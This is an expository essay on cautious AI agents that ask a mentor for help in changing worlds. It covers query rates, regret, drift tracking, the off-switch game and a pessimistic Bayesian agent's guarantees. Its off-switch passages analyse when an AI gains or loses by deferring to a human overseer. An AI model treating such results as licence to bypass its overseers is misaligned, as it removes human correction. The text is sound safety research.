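# Pessimistic and Help-Seeking Agents in Worlds That Keep Changing

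## What cautious agents are promised, and the assumption behind the promise

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, observes what follows, and chooses its next action accordingly. Most learning agents learn by trial and error. This works in a game but not in an operating theatre, where a single error can do harm that no later success can undo, so AI safety researchers have designed more cautious agents. A *pessimistic agent* keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works, drops those that experience makes implausible, and picks the action with the best worst-case value among the rest. A *help-seeking agent* acts alone in situations like those it has met before and otherwise asks a *mentor* to show or take an action. The mentor is a trusted human or a trusted policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Several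 designs combine pessimism with help-seeking.

A new clerk in a company's accounts office might be both pessimistic and willing to ask for help. Suppose an invoice for £5,000 arrives from a supplier the clerk has never heard of. If it is genuine, paying today earns a £100 discount; if it is forged, paying loses the £5,000. Holding it costs at most the £100. A pessimistic clerk therefore holds it as long as forgery remains plausible, even if forgeries are rare. This is safe, but a clerk who holds every strange invoice never finds out which suppliers are real. If the clerk instead asks the finance director, and the director approves the payment, the clerk can pay the next invoice from that supplier without asking.

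Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider graver cases, such as a human doctor who oversees AI surgeons and can take over in tricky situations. They also explain why some outside help is necessary. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, and an agent without help can only guess which is which before trying one.

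### The two promises

Plaut and colleagues set two criteria for such an agent. First, its performance should approach the mentor's, so that its average *regret* per step tends to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Regret is the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point minus the reward the agent collects. Second, the agent should become self-sufficient, so that its *query rate*, the share of steps on which it asks for help, also tends to zero.

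Either criterion is trivial to meet alone. A clerk can match the director perfectly by asking about every invoice, or be self-sufficient from the first morning by never asking. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that a pessimistic agent with Bayesian beliefs can meet both, and *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves the same for a help-seeking agent that must avoid catastrophe. The newest such theorems are in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), whose agent yields to a mentor whenever the reward it expects falls below a threshold.

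Theorists often state the second promise by saying that the number of questions is *sublinear* in T, meaning that it grows more slowly than T. If Q is the number of questions in T steps, this is equivalent to saying that the query rate, Q/T, tends to zero. An agent that asks √T questions asks 100 in the first 10,000 steps, a rate of 1%, and 1,000 in the first million, a rate of 0.1%. This agent never stops asking questions, but its query rate *decays*, meaning that it tends to zero. A query rate that levels off above zero *plateaus*. For example, an agent that asks at every fiftieth step has a constant rate of 2% and has asked 20,000 questions by step one million.

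The equivalence concerns the average over a whole run. An agent that asks at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on asks about √T questions over T steps, yet it is certain to ask at step 1,000,000. Cohen and Hutter prove the stronger result that their agent's probability of asking at a given step tends to zero as the run continues. In the theorem of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, the agent knows T in advance, so the limit compares runs of increasing length and does not by itself imply that questions become rarer towards the end of any one run.

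### Why uncertainty has to run out

Both promises assume that an agent has a limited amount to learn. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes this precise. It defines *epistemic uncertainty* as uncertainty about the environment itself, which more observation could reduce, and measures it as the expected number of bits needed to identify the environment. Observation cannot reduce uncertainty that comes from chance. For example, whether a sound customer pays late this month may be a matter of luck, which no question to the director would settle.

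Suppose the company has 200 suppliers, and the director always books each one under the same one of eight cost codes. If all eight are equally likely, each supplier's code carries three bits of information, so the clerk starts with 600 bits to learn, and that total can never grow. The clerk can learn every code by asking once about each supplier. The clerk's query rate is then 2% after 10,000 invoices and 0.02% after a million, and after the last answer the clerk's entries all match the director's. The clerk performs well and asks less often for the same reason: there was a finite amount to learn, and every question reduced what was left.

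The count also depends on the true code being one of the eight the clerk considers. The corresponding assumption in the theory is *realizability*, which means that the true world (or the true mentor) is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Ebtekar and Cohen make this assumption about the environment, as do Cohen and Hutter.

Suppose a supplier has two possible codes, and each day there is a 1% chance that the director redraws the code by tossing a coin. If the clerk asks for the code and then hears nothing for n days, the chance that the answer still holds is ½ + ½ × 0.99ⁿ, which is 87% after 30 days and 68% after 100. The clerk's note still records exactly what the director said, but it becomes a less reliable guide to the current code as time passes. A clerk who wants to be at least 90% sure must ask again every 23 days, so the query rate levels off at about 4%, whereas one question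 would be enough if the code never changed.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, call the property that the note has lost "information durability". They study *bandits*, problems of repeated choice among options with uncertain rewards. In one example, a player chooses between two coins at each step and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and before each new toss there is a 99% chance that it is swapped for another from the bag. One toss shows which kind of coin the second one is, but that knowledge is almost always worthless by the next turn. The best player ignores the second coin and earns 99 cents a step on average. Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that acts on a random draw from its current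 beliefs, keeps trying the second coin and earns at most 75 cents.

The same paper measures how much new uncertainty an environment adds over time. In a stationary bandit the total over all time is finite, like the clerk's 600 bits. In most changing environments of interest it grows in proportion to time. The counting argument assumes a finite total, so it fails in those environments, but this does not prove that an agent must keep asking for ever. As the coin game shows, if answers go out of date fast enough, it may be sensible to stop looking and settle for the safe option.

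### Four kinds of change

*Slow drift* changes the rules a little at a time. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a robot whose motors lose efficiency over its lifetime, so a policy that was optimal at first stops being optimal. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) reports that temperature and wear cause similar drift throughout industry, and warns of agents that keep relying on outdated records in their stored experience or neural network weights. In the accounts office, prices creep up until an amount that once looked suspicious is ordinary. It is hard to say when the rules changed, but because each change is small, a recent answer is still nearly right.

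With *sudden switches*, the rules stay the same for long stretches and are then replaced. For example, the finance director retires and the successor books everything differently. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (2020) distinguishes such "piecewise-stationary" worlds, where abrupt changes come at unknown moments, from worlds that change smoothly. The agent does become less uncertain between switches, so it is most confident just when a switch makes it wrong.

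*New situations under fixed rules* are a different problem. The director never changes a code and every old answer stays true, but new suppliers keep arriving. An environment that keeps producing situations unlike any met before is *open-ended*. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues allow infinitely many states because an agent in the real world will probably never see the exact same state twice. Whether the query rate decays then depends on how far old answers apply to new situations. The clerk needs few questions if one code covers all stationery firms, but must ask about each new supplier if its code can't be inferred from the others.

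The fourth kind is *change caused by the agent*. Suppliers notice that the clerk pays anything under £500 without question, and they begin to send padded invoices for £480. They would have sent different invoices to a clerk who behaved differently. Much of the theory of changing rewards leaves this case out. In the model of Liu and colleagues, as in the literature they build on, rewards generally evolve in the same way whichever action the agent takes.

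Changes also differ in whether they follow a law that an agent could learn. Suppose the company alternates between two codes on the first day of each quarter. The codes seem to flip without warning to a clerk who ignores the calendar, but a clerk who has seen the pattern knows one fixed rule that takes the date as an input, and has nothing further to ask. Min and Russo (2023) make the same point about night and day in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, where they say it is often clearer to treat a predictable difference as part of the situation. An agent with rich enough hypotheses can do this unaided. Cohen and Hutter let each hypothesis depend on the entire history, so their agent can treat a world that changes by a law as a fixed world with a longer description.

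A law may fix only the odds of a change, however, and then an agent that has learned the law must still ask questions. The clerk may know exactly that the director redraws the code with a 1% chance each day, and must still ask every 23 days. Min and Russo point out that probability theory reserves "nonstationary" for processes with predictable differences between one time and another, whereas writers on bandits use the word when the hidden state may change after the agent has learned it. The 1% rule is stationary in the first sense and nonstationary in the second. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) formally defines a bandit as nonstationary if the distribution of a series of rewards depends on the dates at which the agent collects them. The clerk's code is nonstationary by this definition, because it is the same for invoices a day apart 99.5% of the time, but for invoices 200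 days apart only 57% of the time.

When changes follow no rule, or none among the agent's hypotheses, the agent can't reliably predict the next change from experience. Theorists then assume a limit on how much change can occur, rather than trying to predict it, and ask how far the agent falls behind.

### Three kinds of regret

An agent's regret depends on what it is compared with. *Static regret* is the shortfall against the best fixed policy. *Tracking regret* is the shortfall against the best sequence of policies that switches at most a set number of times. *Dynamic regret* is the shortfall against the best choice at every step. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) traces tracking regret to work by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994 and dynamic regret to Herbster and Warmuth in 2001.

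Two clerks each enter the same ten invoices from one supplier, earning one point for each correct entry. Code A is right for the first five invoices and code B for the last five. The first clerk starts with A, notices the change late, and switches to B at the eighth invoice, so she scores 8. The second never notices the change, uses A throughout, and scores 5.

| Comparison | Comparator's score | Regret of the late clerk (8) | Regret of the clerk who never changes (5) |
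|---|---|---|---|
| Static: one code throughout | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Tracking: at most one switch | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Dynamic: best code each time | 10 | 2 | 5 |

A negative regret means that the clerk beat the comparator. The zero entry matters more because it belongs to a clerk who gets every invoice wrong after the switch. That clerk's static regret would still be zero with ten million invoices instead of ten, if the switch still came halfway. An agent can therefore meet a guarantee of sublinear static regret while being wrong half the time. The first promise to cautious agents has the same weakness whenever the mentor follows one fixed policy that has gone out of date.

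Tracking and dynamic regret agree here because the best code changes only once. Now suppose the third invoice is an oddity for which B happens to be right. The late clerk now scores 7. The best single code, B, scores 6, the best sequence with one switch scores 9, and the best choice each time still scores 10, so the clerk's regrets against them are −1, 2 and 3 respectively. Dynamic regret counts the clerk's miss on the third invoice, a one-off that nobody could have foreseen. *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. It calls comparison with the best choice at every step the worst-case form of dynamic regret, and argues that this form can lead an algorithm to fit the noise in individual losses. The paper's broader form allows comparison with any sequence of choices.

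The static comparison also depends on what counts as a policy. If the invoices carry dates, "A until 30 June, B afterwards" is a single fixed policy. It scores 10 in the original example, so the static comparison becomes as demanding as the other two. A fixed policy can account for change in this way only if the change follows a rule.

No algorithm can promise low dynamic regret against unlimited change, so the guarantees include a measure of how much change occurs. One such measure is the *variation budget*, V_T, which is the sum over all steps of the largest change in any option's reward from one step to the next. In the ten-invoice example it is 1, and with the oddity it is 3. Wang and colleagues cite a result that, for a learner that does well on every stretch of time, dynamic regret grows no faster than about T^(2/3) × V_T^(1/3). With a budget of 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants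 and logarithms, the bound is 10,000, or 1% per step, and the percentage keeps falling as T grows if the budget stays at 1. If rewards instead move by a thousandth of their range at every step, the budget is T/1,000 and the bound becomes T/10. The learner could then lose an average of a tenth of the maximum reward per step and still meet the guarantee, however long it runs. This bound applies to a learner that receives feedback after every step without having to ask for it.

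## Estimating one quantity that never stops moving

Slow drift is easiest to analyse when the agent has only one number to learn. Suppose a supplier offers a discount for early payment. The value of early payment to the company, after lost interest, changes a little every day and can fall below zero. The clerk can't see this value but can ask the finance director for a quick estimate.

Each night the value, measured in hundreds of pounds, takes a random step with mean zero and variance q. Each estimate of it has a random error with variance r. Both are normally distributed, and the clerk knows q and r. The figures below use q = 0.01 and r = 1, so a typical nightly step is £10 and a typical error is £100.

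If the value never moved (q = 0), the clerk could average the director's estimates. The variance of the average after t estimates is r/t, so the typical error is £10 after 100 days and £1 after 10,000. In this simplest case of the fixed-world guarantee, uncertainty tends to zero, so the clerk eventually reaches any desired accuracy and can stop asking.

### Where the uncertainty settles

Each day, the clerk's uncertainty falls when an estimate arrives and grows when the quantity drifts. Let P be the variance of the clerk's belief just before an estimate arrives. The best way to combine the old belief with the new estimate is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which leaves a variance of Pr/(P + r). The drift then adds q. This two-part update is the *Kalman filter*, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity through noisy measurements.

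The variance stops changing when the night adds exactly what the estimate removed:

P = Pr/(P + r) + q.

Multiplying through by P + r gives P² = qP + qr, and the positive solution is

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

For q = 0.01 and r = 1, this is about 0.105 before each estimate, a typical error of £32, and 0.095 just after. Ten more years of daily estimates would not lower either figure. In *Buying Data Over Time*, Immorlica, Kash and Lucier (2021) work through the case where q and r are both 1 and get a settled variance of 0.618 after each estimate, which is consistent with the formula's 1.618 before it.

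When q is small, P is close to √(qr), so uncertainty falls much more slowly than drift. Reducing the drift variance by a factor of 100, to q = 0.0001, reduces P only by a factor of about 10, to about 0.01.

A clerk who ignored the drift and kept averaging would do far worse. After 1,000 days this clerk would believe the typical error to be about £3. But the average gives a three-year-old estimate the same weight as yesterday's, so its true error variance is about qt/3, or 3.3, a typical error of £183.

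### How often the clerk must ask

The director's time is valuable, so suppose the clerk may skip days but must keep the variance at or below a ceiling V. The natural rule is to wait until the variance reaches V and then ask. One answer takes it from V down to Vr/(V + r), a drop of V²/(V + r). The variance then climbs by q a day, so it takes V²/(q(V + r)) days to get back to the ceiling. The query rate is therefore about

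q(V + r)/V².

It is only approximate because the clerk has to wait a whole number of days between questions. The rate is 30% for V = 0.2, a typical error of £45, and 6% for V = 0.5, a typical error of £71. Lowering the ceiling to 0.105 raises the rate to 100%, as it should, because even daily questions can't hold the variance below P.

| Drift variance per day, q | Ceiling V = 0.2 | Ceiling V = 0.5 |
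|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% of days | 6% of days |
| 0.001 | 3% of days | 0.6% of days |
| 0 | 5 questions in all | 2 questions in all |

For a fixed ceiling, the rate is proportional to q, so it falls to zero only if q does. Even if the director always knew the exact value (r = 0), the rate would still be q/V, or 5% at the lower ceiling.

The same reasoning applies when drift dies away. The total number of questions is roughly (V + r)/V² times the total variance drift has added, so it grows sublinearly exactly when that variance does. For example, if the daily variance on day t is 0.01/√t, the clerk with V = 0.2 asks about 60 questions in the first 10,000 days and about 600 in the first million.

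Asking when variance reaches a ceiling is also the best policy when each question carries a penalty. *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (Dance and Silander, 2017) proves this for an agent that minimises the discounted sum of its variance and its question penalties. Suppose answers are exact and the penalty for one question equals that for c units of variance held for a day. If drift adds q to the variance each day, a ceiling of V gives an average daily penalty of about V/2 for variance and cq/V for questions. The total is lowest at V = √(2cq), which gives a query rate of √(q/2c). An agent facing a hundredth of the drift variance asks a tenth as often, rather than a hundredth, because its best ceiling is also lower.

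An agent may also stop asking because it has given up. In a related control problem, Dance and Silander's optimal threshold can be infinite, which means the agent never looks. Immorlica and colleagues give their agent a default action with a fixed loss, much like the clerk's option of holding an invoice. In their example q and r are 1, the default has a loss of 0.75, and the agent is allowed one look per round on average but may save looks for later. Looking once every round gives an average loss of 0.618. Looking twice every second round, and using the default in between, lowers the loss to 0.582. Using the default for two rounds and then looking twice in each of the next two lowers it to 0.576. The best policies alternate long stretches of looking and of relying on the default.

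In all these examples the clerk could schedule every question in advance, because the variance depends on when the answers come and not on their content. A fixed schedule is no longer best when the hidden state can switch suddenly. In another of Immorlica and colleagues' models, the state has two values and flips with a small probability each round. The best policy there checks occasionally at a steady rate, and checks many times in quick succession whenever the answers suggest a flip.

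### Lasting uncertainty without lasting deference

So far the clerk has wanted to know the value for its own sake. Usually an agent wants to know it in order to make a decision, and an uncertain agent may still have little reason to hand the decision to someone else. The *off-switch game*, from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, makes this measurable. A robot can take an action that is worth u to a human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human allow or stop it. The human knows u and the robot doesn't. A robot that decides alone gets the larger of E[u] and 0, where E denotes the average over its beliefs. If a rational human decides, the action goes ahead only when u is positive, so the robot can expect E[max(u, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

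E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks u could be on either side of zero. With normal beliefs, it grows with the variance and shrinks as the mean moves away from zero.

Suppose the clerk, who gets the daily quick estimates, can also ask the director to work out the exact value of early payment and make the decision. The clerk's variance has settled at 0.105. If the clerk's best estimate is 0, the gain from deferring is about 0.13, or £13. If the best estimate is 1 (£100), the gain is about 0.0001, or a penny. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, but in the second, knowing the exact value would almost never change the decision.

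If the director's time costs £1 per decision, the clerk gains by deferring only when the best estimate is within about £48 of zero. That estimate moves like a random walk, which spends a shrinking fraction of its time near any one value. If it starts at zero, the clerk defers on about 7.7√T of the first T days, or roughly 8% of the first 10,000 and 0.8% of the first million. The rate of deferral tends to zero even though the uncertainty never shrinks.

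The quick estimates can also become less frequent. A clerk whose best estimate is £100 could go about 24 days without another quick estimate before the gain from deferring reached £1. Keeping the variance below a fixed ceiling therefore takes more questions than making good decisions does.

Deferring is worth less if the director makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who approves an action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value. Suppose the director wrongly stops a £100 gain 12% of the time and makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the clerk's variance is still 0.105, deferring gains about £5 when the best estimate is zero and loses about £11 when it is £100. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

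Whether an AI should defer also depends on what it knows compared with the human. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove that an AI which knows everything the human knows need never defer, even if both are uncertain, and that an AI which knows no more than a rational human can always defer. If the clerk and the director both learned the value of early payment from the same unreliable market report, the clerk would always be uncertain but would have no reason to ask.

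In the cases in between, each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the human knows which version is running. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the computer on the old one. The best plan is for the AI to run old code without asking and to ask about new code. This has an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 for always asking. These results assume that asking carries no penalty, which Garber and colleagues say the original game's main results also require.

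### From one number to a whole function

Most agents have to choose among many actions whose values all drift. The clerk might choose how many days early to pay, and each number of days has its own value. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher, 2016) models this with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A *kernel* sets how closely the values at two points are related, so when the agent tries one action, it also learns about similar ones.

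At step t the reward for action x is f_t(x). The first function f_1 is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and then

f_{t+1}(x) = √(1 − ε) f_t(x) + √ε g_{t+1}(x),

where each g is a fresh, independent draw from the same process and ε, between 0 and 1, is the rate of drift. If ε is 0 nothing changes, and if ε is 1 every step brings an unrelated function. The agent chooses an action, observes its reward with some noise, and chooses again. The authors measure its dynamic regret.

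At any one point x, the value drifts much like the clerk's number, except that the factor √(1 − ε) pulls it back towards zero. This keeps the value's variance constant over time, at 1 in the standard version. If an agent observed the same point at every step with r = 1, the agent's variance just before each observation would settle at √ε, or 0.1 for ε = 0.01.

The pull towards zero changes the earlier conclusion about deference, because the best estimate keeps returning to zero and making the decision close again. If the clerk's value behaved this way, with the same £1 charge for the director's time, the clerk would defer on about three days in eight indefinitely. So under lasting uncertainty, deference levels off if the decision keeps returning to a close call, and decays if it drifts away from one.

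### Why regret grows in proportion to T

In a fixed world, GP-UCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, has sublinear regret. It tries the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and an uncertainty bonus. This optimism makes it experiment when it is uncertain, whereas a pessimistic agent would hold back or ask for help. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that under drift at any fixed ε, no algorithm can have expected regret that grows more slowly than T.

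The proof gives the agent more information than it could ever have by revealing the whole previous function, without noise, just before each choice. The agent's best choice is then the point where that function peaked. But the fresh draw g has since tilted the function slightly, giving it a slope of √ε × s at the old peak, where s is the slope of g there. If the old peak has curvature c, the new peak lies about √ε × s/c away, and the function is about εs²/(2c) higher there than at the old peak. The agent therefore loses an amount proportional to ε per step on average, and to εT over T steps. It cannot avoid this loss because it cannot predict the fresh draw.

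*Asymptotic Performance of Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (Bardou and Thiran, 2025) shows that whether average regret plateaus depends on how the function moves. GP-UCB's average regret tends to zero on a function that repeats in a cycle but plateaus on one that wanders smoothly without repeating, even when both move equally fast from one step to the next. Both functions have variation budgets that grow in proportion to time, so a bound based on that budget doesn't distinguish them.

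Long-run regret depends on whether new observations keep bringing information that past ones could not have supplied. If the quantity is a mixture of cycles with fixed frequencies, the agent can learn their amplitudes once. If some of the movement is instead spread over a continuous band of frequencies, new information arrives at a constant rate and every algorithm's regret grows linearly. A small share of such movement is enough, and in the simulations the plateau remained even when it made up only 1% of the variation.

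The drifting point with settled variance 0.1 fits this account. Each noisy observation of it gives the agent ½ log₂(1.1), or nearly 0.07 bits, no matter how many came before. After about 8,700 observations of this single number, the agent has gained more than the 600 bits in the clerk's fixed cost codes.

Bardou and Thiran's lower bound on regret is usually very small, and they point out that it does not rule out an agent staying within some tolerance of the best action. They conclude that regret tending to zero is the wrong target for practical problems and that designers should compare how steeply regret grows.

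### Two ways of forgetting

GP-UCB does badly under drift because it gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Bogunovic and colleagues tested two remedies. R-GP-UCB discards all its data at regular intervals. TV-GP-UCB keeps all its data but gives an observation n steps old a weight of (1 − ε)^(n/2) in its estimates, which is the correct weight if the model is right. At ε = 0.01, the weight is about 0.6 after 100 steps and 0.1 after 460.

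For the *squared exponential kernel*, which produces very smooth functions, the proven upper bounds on regret over a long run are of order T × ε^(1/8) for resetting and T × ε^(1/6) for fading, ignoring logarithms. Both bounds are necessarily proportional to T, but the bound on loss per step shrinks as drift slows. The best interval between resets is of order ε^(−1/4), which grows as drift slows because data stays useful for longer.

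In simulations with ε between 0.001 and 0.03, fading always beat resetting, and the resetting algorithm's regret jumped after each reset. Overestimating ε raised regret slowly. Underestimating it slightly did no harm, but larger underestimates raised regret quickly, and assuming no drift at all was the worst choice tested.

The algorithms were also run on measurements from 46 temperature sensors in a laboratory in Berkeley. Every ten minutes the agent activated one sensor, trying to find the hottest. Three days of data were used to set the parameters and two days to test. Plain GP-UCB did well at first but finished barely better than picking sensors at random, while fading did best. On traffic data from a Californian highway, where the agent looked for the fastest-moving stretch, fading beat GP-UCB on most test days. The two were about equal on days when the best sensors hardly changed. Each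 of these runs lasted only 84 steps, so data had little time to go stale. Neither data set follows the model exactly, so the results suggest that fading is useful beyond the theory, but they are weak evidence about whether regret levels off over long runs.

### Exploring at a constant rate

The 2016 analysis requires the weight on the uncertainty bonus, β, to grow with the logarithm of time, because it makes one statement of confidence covering every step, which has to become more cautious as the run gets longer. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, prove that a constant β is enough when ε is above zero. They make a separate statement of confidence for each step and accept that a small share of them will be false. At such a step the agent can lose at most the gap between the best and worst actions, and the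 average gap doesn't grow with time. The agent also can't become permanently overconfident, since fading makes it uncertain again about any action it has neglected.

With a tighter estimate of how much information the observations can carry, this gives expected regret per step of order ε^(1/4) for the squared exponential kernel. The table compares this rate with the 2016 bounds for runs long enough that the drift dominates, leaving out constants and logarithms.

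| Drift ε | Lower bound, any algorithm | Resetting (2016) | Fading (2016) | Fading, constant β (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

At ε = 0.0001, the best upper bound is still a thousand times the lower bound. The theory therefore establishes that regret per step levels off, and at a lower level when drift is slower, but it leaves very uncertain where regret levels off.

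The new analysis also suggests that β, the weight on uncertainty, should increase with the logarithm of 1/ε, so it should be larger when drift is slower. When drift is slow, the remaining uncertainty is small and anything the agent learns stays useful for longer, so each unit of uncertainty deserves more weight. Simulations over 10,000 steps were consistent with this, with the best constant β at about 2.1 for ε = 0.1, 4.3 for ε = 0.01 and 6.4 for ε = 0.001. A wide range of constants did better than a growing schedule from the 2016 paper, which reaches 8.5 by the end of such a run. The method requires knowing ε, and the proof does not cover ε = 0.

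Mandl and Kekkonen also work out that if an agent observes only every n steps, the effective drift between observations is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01, observing every tenth step gives a drift of 0.096 per observation. For the single point with r = 1, this raises the settled variance before each observation from 0.10 to 0.31.

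## A pessimistic Bayesian agent in a world that keeps changing

The clerk in the last section knew how fast the value of early payment drifted and only had to track it. An agent in an unfamiliar world does not know what will change or by what rule. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent for this situation. Its hypotheses can include rules for how the world changes, so both promises can hold in a changing world. The promises can fail if the world keeps changing in ways that no hypothesis covers, or if the mentor knows something the agent cannot see.

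### How the agent decides

A *world-model* assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given the whole history and the action just taken. The agent may hold infinitely many world-models, but they must be countable so that each can have a positive weight while the weights add up to 1. The starting weights are the *prior*. After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the observation and reward that occurred, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*.

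The designer sets a number β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and adds them to a set, starting with the highest, until their combined weight exceeds β. A policy's *value* under a model is the expected total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent finds each policy's lowest value under any model in the set, and follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

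Suppose β is 0.95, and the clerk gives 90% weight to a new supplier being genuine and 8% to its being a forger. The "genuine" model alone falls short of 95%, so the set also includes the "forger" model, and the clerk holds the invoice. If evidence later raises the weight of "genuine" to 96%, the set needs only that model, and the clerk pays.

The agent also holds a countable collection of *mentor-models*, each a policy the mentor might be following, and updates their weights only when the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, with probabilities equal to their posterior weights, and calculates the value X of that mentor's policy in that world. It asks if X exceeds Y + Z, where Y is the agent's own worst-case value and Z is a random positive number. For example, if Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, X = 0.8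 and Y = 0.5 give a 15% chance of asking. The agent also asks whenever Y is 0, because every policy might then be worthless.

### Three guarantees and the lemma behind them

Cohen and Hutter assume realizability for both the mentor and the world, and real rewards that never fall below some small positive number. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least that of the mentor's policy from the same point, minus a gap that tends to zero (their Corollary 6). The probability of asking also tends to zero (Corollary 7). The paper gives no time by which either becomes small.

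Theorem 11 concerns safety. Let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within limits on running time and memory that the designer chooses. The agent may still let the mentor cause E. But the probability that the agent ever causes E itself, when E has never happened before, is at most

(1 − β)/(c_E w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c_E is the prior weight of a twin world divided by w. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Experience before E therefore can't change the ratio of their weights. If β is close enough to 1, the twin stays in the agent's set, and any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore prefers another policy, or asks for help if every policy has a worst-case value of zero. The designers don't need to describe E or even think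 of it.

The proof also requires that the weight of the truth not fall too far. The reciprocal of that weight is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. A positive martingale has at most a 1-in-c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. So the weight of the truth has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

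Corollaries 6 and 7 rest on a lemma about *merging*. A model merges with the truth if the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event, however distant, tends to zero. If a model does not merge, its weight tends to zero. The limits of the weights add up to 1, and the limit for the truth is positive, so the models that cover β eventually all come from a finite group that has merged with the truth. The worst case among them is then close to the true value.

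This applies only to the consequences of what the agent actually does, including asking. Suppose the mentor's policy were repeatedly better by some fixed margin. At those times the agent would ask with probability above some fixed positive level, and the answers would make its predictions about the mentor's policy accurate. Since the agent could copy that policy, its own worst-case value would rise to match. The mentor's advantage therefore cannot keep recurring, so the agent eventually has no reason to ask.

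### Change that follows a law

None of this requires a world with fixed rules. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves the basic convergence result for sequence prediction without assuming that the sequence is stationary. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a world that gives a reward only if the agent correctly says whether the current step number is prime or composite. The right answer keeps changing irregularly forever, but one short program describes it.

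The agent can still be badly prepared for a change that it has considered. Suppose the clerk gives half the prior weight to "code A for ever" and the other half to models in which the code is A until day n and B from then on, with a weight of 1/(2n(n + 1)) for each n. After t days without a switch, the weight of "A for ever" is (t + 1)/(t + 2). With β = 0.99, this is the only model left in the clerk's set after 99 quiet days, so the clerk then ignores the possibility of a switch. With β = 0.9999, that takes 9,999 days. In general, caution about a switch lasts roughly 1/(1 − β) quiet days.

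If the switch comes on day 1,000, the clerk with β = 0.99 enters one wrong code. That error rules out every model except the true one, and the clerk makes no more mistakes. This is consistent with Corollaries 6 and 7, which concern only the long run. The safety theorem also holds, but it guarantees nothing here. The true model's prior weight was about one in two million, so the bound on the probability of failure is about 20,000 even if c_E is 1.

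### When the world keeps needing new bits

Suppose instead that a tax authority issues a new rule every 30 days, and each rule moves the supplier to one of eight codes for reasons that none of the clerk's models captures. Each rule takes three bits to write down. A model that fits the first 300 days must contain ten rules, or 30 bits. If the clerk spreads the prior evenly over the possibilities, each further bit halves the weight of the model that turns out to be right. More generally, if the world needs N new bits every K steps, the weight of the truth over the first t steps is about

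w = 2^(−Nt/K).

Another prior could favour some sequences of rules only by taking weight from others. As t grows, the weight tends to zero, so no single model that fits the world for ever has positive weight.

The weight matters because it limits how much a Bayesian agent can get wrong. For an agent that predicts a sequence, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* proves that the expected total of its squared prediction errors, summed over all time, is at most ln(1/w). This cap is zero for an agent that is certain of the truth from the start, and it grows as the prior weight shrinks, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. In the world of 200 suppliers with fixed codes, 600 bits give a cap of 416. Spread over a million steps, that is 0.0004 per step. In the tax example the cap is

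ln(1/w) = (Nt/K) ln 2,

which is 0.069t. It is 693 after 10,000 days and 69,300 after a million, so the average error it allows per day never falls.

A growing cap does not prove that the errors keep growing. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves that such bounds are tight in some cases, so no better bound exists in general. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* adds that, for a deterministic sequence, the number of errors is of the order of the number of bits needed to describe the sequence. In the tax example, if each rule is equally likely to pick any of the eight codes, every predictor has a 7/8 chance of getting the first invoice after a new rule wrong. On average, that is about 0.03 errors a day forever, a little under half of what the cap allows.

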